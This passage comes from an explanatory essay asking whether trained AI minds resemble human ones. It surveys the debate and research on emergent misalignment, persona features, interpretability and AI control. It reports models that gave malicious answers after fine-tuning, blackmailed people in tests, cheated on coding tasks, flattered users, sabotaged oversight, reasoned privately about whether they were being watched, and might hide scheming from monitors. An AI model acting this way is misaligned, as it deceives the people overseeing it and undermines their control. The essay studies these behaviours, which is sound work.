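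One critic of the post suggested a test of how much a model relies on human thinking. The model would first predict how a news story will turn out, then write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the second answer is better, some of the model's ability comes from following steps it learned from people. The critic expected the first method to do better in some ways and the second in others.

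A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said in 2024 that the question was starting to matter less in practice, because developers were already adding machine-written text and reinforcement learning to training. This change also weakens Cannell's argument, since both posts are about learning from human text.

### "This doesn't help much"

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument from human data in *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page of their book's online supplement. They agree that such training makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, "but this doesn't help much". They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters trying to produce the collected works of Shakespeare. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and changing each typo to the closest real word would make success astronomically more likely, but the monkeys would still fail.

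The arithmetic is easier to see with a shorter text. Random typing on a typewriter with 26 letters and a space bar produces "to be or not to be" about once in 6 × 10^25 attempts (27^18). It produces "to be" about once in 14 million attempts (27^5), which is four billion billion times more likely but still very unlikely on any given attempt.

The comparison assumes that human data leaves a great deal to chance, which Pope and Gyges deny. A commenter under Pope's post suggested that human values might take a great many bits to specify from scratch, but fewer once an AI has learned from Common Crawl, because you only need to point to something it already knows. The commenter thought this would probably still take a lot of bits. If luck had to supply all of them, the chance of success would be 1 in 1,024 for ten bits and about 1 in 10^15 for fifty. Nobody knows how many bits are needed or how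 many training would supply.

Today's models can recite long stretches of *Hamlet* because they trained on it. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly answer that reciting something is different from caring about it. They grant that AIs learn facts about words like "love" and "kindness", but doubt that AIs will pursue what we mean by those words.

They add that even an AI that cared about people would have to care in the right way, which they call a narrow target. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they imagine an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences could interfere too.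 Just as humans who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change us in some ways.

A footnote to the same page makes the target look less impossible, because developers wouldn't have to list every human value and weight each one correctly. In principle, they could instead build an AI motivated to do what people mean. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could manage this one day, though not with today's coarse training methods. If so, the main obstacle is getting training to attach an AI's motives to an idea it already understands, rather than the number of human values.

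Pope thinks training can produce an AI near human minds, because how well a model learns a behaviour roughly follows the amount of data that demonstrates it, and human text is full of people acting on human values. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can behave well in training for many different reasons, and that most of them won't lead to good behaviour once it is much smarter and has far more options. Gyges objects that a long list of bad outcomes is another counting argument, which matters only if training picks among them blindly. That is a fair criticism of the list, but Yudkowsky and Soares also cite evidence about actual training, such as AIs that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic, which presumably no developer intended.

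An AI near the human dot wouldn't necessarily be safe. Cannell is confident that AIs will resemble us, but he calls them dangerous, "for we are dangerous". One of Pope's commenters pointed out that a more human-like AI might want to torture people, while a paperclip maximizer has no interest in doing so.

### Karpathy's optimization pressures

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, restated the wide-space picture in *The space of minds* in November 2025, describing a large space in which animal minds are a single point or a little cloud. He argues that language models are different because of what shaped each kind of mind, and this argument doesn't depend on how large the space is.

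Natural selection in a dangerous world gave animals fear, a drive to stay alive, and a great deal of brainpower for dealing with one another. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Developers then add reinforcement learning on set problems, and keep the versions that bring users back most often. Karpathy argues that, as a result, models try to guess what task they are in to collect the reward, flatter users, and have more uneven abilities than animals. Selection favours all-round competence in animals because failing at one important task can kill them, but developers don't discard a model because it can't count the letter r in "strawberry".

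Karpathy admits that the contrast is "muddled", because models are still rooted in human artifacts, and he has called them ghosts or spirits to distinguish them from animals. In his account, models first learn to imitate text, and everything else gets "bolted on" to that. In 2023 Pope described a recipe with relatively little reinforcement learning, but Karpathy describes a growing amount, so a model might be fairly close to the human dot after pre-training and then move away from it. How far it moves probably depends on what the rewards are for. Even Gyges, who thinks most training targets carry human ideas, makes an exception for pure mathematics.

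## What current language models show

Pope and Cannell reasoned about how training works and predicted that trained AI would resemble us. Researchers can also examine the models that training has produced. A model can be human-like in one respect and very strange in another, so researchers need to ask separately whether its representations, its calculations and its motives resemble ours.

### Do models represent the world as people do?

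Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations of reality converge. They expect this even when one network learns only from text and another only from images. If they were right, and if human brains had arrived at the same representation, capable models would represent the world much as we do. That would support Pope's argument, which requires trained minds to resemble ours and not only one another.

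Huh and colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that an image model treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. Better language models had more matches.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the matches mostly disappear in a bigger collection. Their image and language models agreed on 13.5 percent of neighbours with 1,024 pairs, and on 0.8 percent with 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a photo of a car may be the only other car, so both models pick it. In a huge one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Picking the same ten items out of 15 million is also a much harder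 test, and agreement held steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. But two image models, or two text models, kept agreeing even on the harder test. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point to another problem: bigger networks can look more alike by accident, because they have more numbers and layers in which to find a match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data gave. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Agreement about which items are neighbours still correlated with ability at about 0.85, but Koepke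 and colleagues think that this, too, is only agreement about broad categories, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace such disagreements to the studies' different criteria of similarity.

While these studies compare models with other models, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses brain scans to compare them with people. Centaur is a language model that researchers *fine-tuned*, or trained further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, in this case people's choices in psychology experiments. This was supposed to make its internal activity match human brain activity more closely. But general-purpose models could also produce patterns of activity across brain regions that correlated strongly with real scans, at about 0.93 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper warns that such a correlation doesn't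 show that a model thinks by the same process as a person.

So the evidence for shared broad categories is fairly good, and the evidence for anything finer is weak.

### Do they compute as people do?

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a substitute for the model from parts that are easier to interpret, then tracked how those parts influenced one another.

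At school, you learn to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model instead used two routes at once. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method, including carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them. Yudkowsky had this gap between explanation and method in mind when he compared a model to an actress. But people also estimate and rely on memorised sums, and psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often give wrong accounts of their own thinking.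 The mismatch alone doesn't make the model alien, though an adult who has just done the same sum can usually tell you whether they carried the 1.

The errors models make are another clue. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few humans would make, sometimes in the same subject. They add that such a mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, since humans also find some tasks that look easy nearly impossible.

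Nobody can yet say how typical the addition example is. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Are their motives human-like?

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The users in these examples hadn't asked for the holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, sometimes expressing a wish to harm or rule over people. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

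*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ten quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. When they trained another model, o3-mini, only by scoring wrong answers higher, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona.

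Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They broke its internal activity into about 2.1 million features, each a direction that tends to stand for a recognisable idea, and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the bad training. When they turned each one up and down, ten had a strong effect. The strongest was a feature they called the "toxic persona", which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in the training text. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and the misaligned versions behaved better when it was turned down.

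Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, offer a general explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a language model learns to portray many personas, or consistent characters, during pre-training, because predicting a politician's speech or a quarrel on a forum requires some model of the people involved. Later training picks out one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Each training example then works as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

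A made-up example shows how this could produce emergent misalignment. Suppose one character in 100 is malicious, and a malicious programmer plants a security hole half the time, while any other programmer does so one time in 1,000. After a single planted hole, the chance that the programmer is malicious rises from 1 percent to about 83 percent. A malicious programmer is also likely to say malicious things about other subjects. Real fine-tuning is messier, and Marks and colleagues think it probably involves more than this kind of updating. But the idea explains why the same code doesn't make the model broadly misaligned when the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of bad character.

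Learned characters would also explain some odd behaviour that developers had no reason to reward. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Humans have written a lot about paperclip maximizers, so the model could have learned that character from their writing.

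### What learned characters would not explain

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the persona account may describe a correlation more than a mechanism. Fine-tuning might instead be undoing a model's earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation, since a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned after the same fine-tuning.

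One of Zhang and colleagues' own results is harder for the persona account to explain. They fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers made the models broadly misaligned, as you would expect if bad answers suggest a bad character. But the most upvoted answers did too, though less strongly, and it isn't obvious why good chemistry answers would suggest a bad character. Zhang and colleagues also scored how harmful a model's answers were before and after fine-tuning. The pre-trained and misaligned models' scores correlated only weakly across questions, at about 0.3, so the characters learned in pre-training can't fully explain the misalignment.

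Some behaviour doesn't resemble that of any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then apologised and corrected itself. Strings of near-gibberish can make some models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the underlying network portraying the Assistant badly, much as a novelist who thinks water boils at 50°C will write a chemist who thinks so too. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to refute if human-like behaviour counts as the character and everything else counts as the network portraying it badly.

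It is also unclear whether anything besides the character has goals. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the network does have its own goals and is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant a dice problem and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, while the pre-trained version was typically close to even on tests like this. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that it isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles which view is right.

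### Whether more reinforcement learning changes this

Karpathy's account suggests a drift away from the human dot, which is clearly possible in principle. Networks that learned chess and Go entirely by reinforcement learning became superhuman without training on any human games, so whatever goals they have didn't come from human characters. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would make language models less like their pre-trained versions. They also say that the persona account didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when such training increased a lot, but they didn't measure this.

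A December 2025 talk by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, includes a more worrying example from an OpenAI model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a reinforcement learning task. Phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaimed marinade" keep appearing between remarks about whether anyone is watching. People don't write like this, but Carlsmith says it is unclear what to make of it. The phrases might be meaningless filler around fairly ordinary reasoning about getting caught.

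In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning moved models toward a recognisable human type, the bad boy. When they instead rewarded a model for cheating on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. All of these experiments added a relatively short period of training to models that had already learned from human text, so we can't infer from them where a model would end up if reinforcement learning made up most of its training.

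### Does a safe AI need human-like motives?

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, questions how much of this matters for safety. Carlsmith wrote it shortly before joining Anthropic.

He first asks anyone comparing AI and human minds to state the level of description they are using. He thinks they should compare how the whole systems behave. Finding that an AI's behaviour comes from a tangle of strange internal rules doesn't settle the comparison, because human behaviour comes from a tangle too. By his standard, the model that adds 36 and 59 in an unusual way does fine, because it gets 95.

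Carlsmith also thinks pessimists count the evidence unfairly. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved so erratically that many people took it as a sign that alignment is hard. Carlsmith argues that anyone who learned something from Sydney should also learn something from how few similar cases have followed, and from models behaving well in situations unlike their training data. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a model's friendliness is weak evidence, because developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. This is a good reply about what a model says of itself, but a weaker one about how it handles a task that nobody trained it on.

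In his main argument, Carlsmith grants that AIs may have alien motives. He agrees with the narrow-target reply that if a superintelligence reshaped the world to suit its own goals, even slightly wrong goals could be disastrous. But he doesn't want anyone to build such a system. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do things like lie to their developers or resist being shut down, and he thinks this leaves more room for error. He compares them to image classifiers, which process images differently from people. You can alter a photo of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus while people still see a gorilla, but classifiers work reasonably well on ordinary new photos. Similarly, an AI might care about "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty in some peculiar cases, and still be honest whenever it matters.

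Someone in the audience at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that an image classifier doesn't search for anything. A capable AI would search hard for the best thing to do, and two people who agree about every ordinary case can still disagree badly about the bizarre options such a search turns up. Carlsmith agreed that this is a reason to worry, but he hopes refusals can work as a filter. An honest person rules out lying rather than searching for the most honest action imaginable.

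He admits that a filter can miss some ways of gaining power. If you stop an AI from lying, but it still has a long-term goal that power would serve, it may find a way to gain power without lying, even if its idea of honesty is exactly ours. He also concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what an AI will do the first time it has a real chance to take over, and that such an AI has to be far more reliable than a cat classifier. He finds it plausible that current methods produce alien motives, calls this "extremely scary", and wants early AIs to help us find a way to build later ones that doesn't depend on such motives.

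The classifier comparison shows that a system can be reliable without being human-like. It doesn't show that AIs will be reliable enough, and Carlsmith doesn't claim it does.

### Whether anyone can test the pessimists' prediction

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares have protected their theory from evidence, because it makes predictions about future superintelligence but no testable ones about earlier systems. The three have a stake in the debate, since they founded Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. When current models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say that many different motives could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but you would still eat one unless you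 had specific evidence of a plot.

Yudkowsky and Soares do list evidence of "alien drives", including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person. They are right about most of the list, and the persona account supports them. But people have done almost every bad thing a chatbot can do in text, so a "human drives" theory, too, could explain nearly any misbehaviour.

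Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the pessimists. One said that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that a logical argument about the future can be sound before anyone has data. Another called alien preferences a red herring, since a human who became superintelligent could also be a disaster. The first reply is a reason the evidence might be missing, but it isn't evidence for the theory. Barnett and colleagues say that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever catch them doing so. If that counts against the theory, the theory is at least partly testable, so they can't also dismiss it as untestable.

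Carlsmith says it would count in the pessimists' favour if an AI reasoned privately that it is alien to humans, that its favourite world would be worthless to them, and that it should therefore scheme to take over. He wrote in November 2025 that he knew of no such case, and that this was interesting because models were starting to have the abilities such scheming needs. This test could miss an AI that is good enough at scheming, because it would have a reason not to write that reasoning down.
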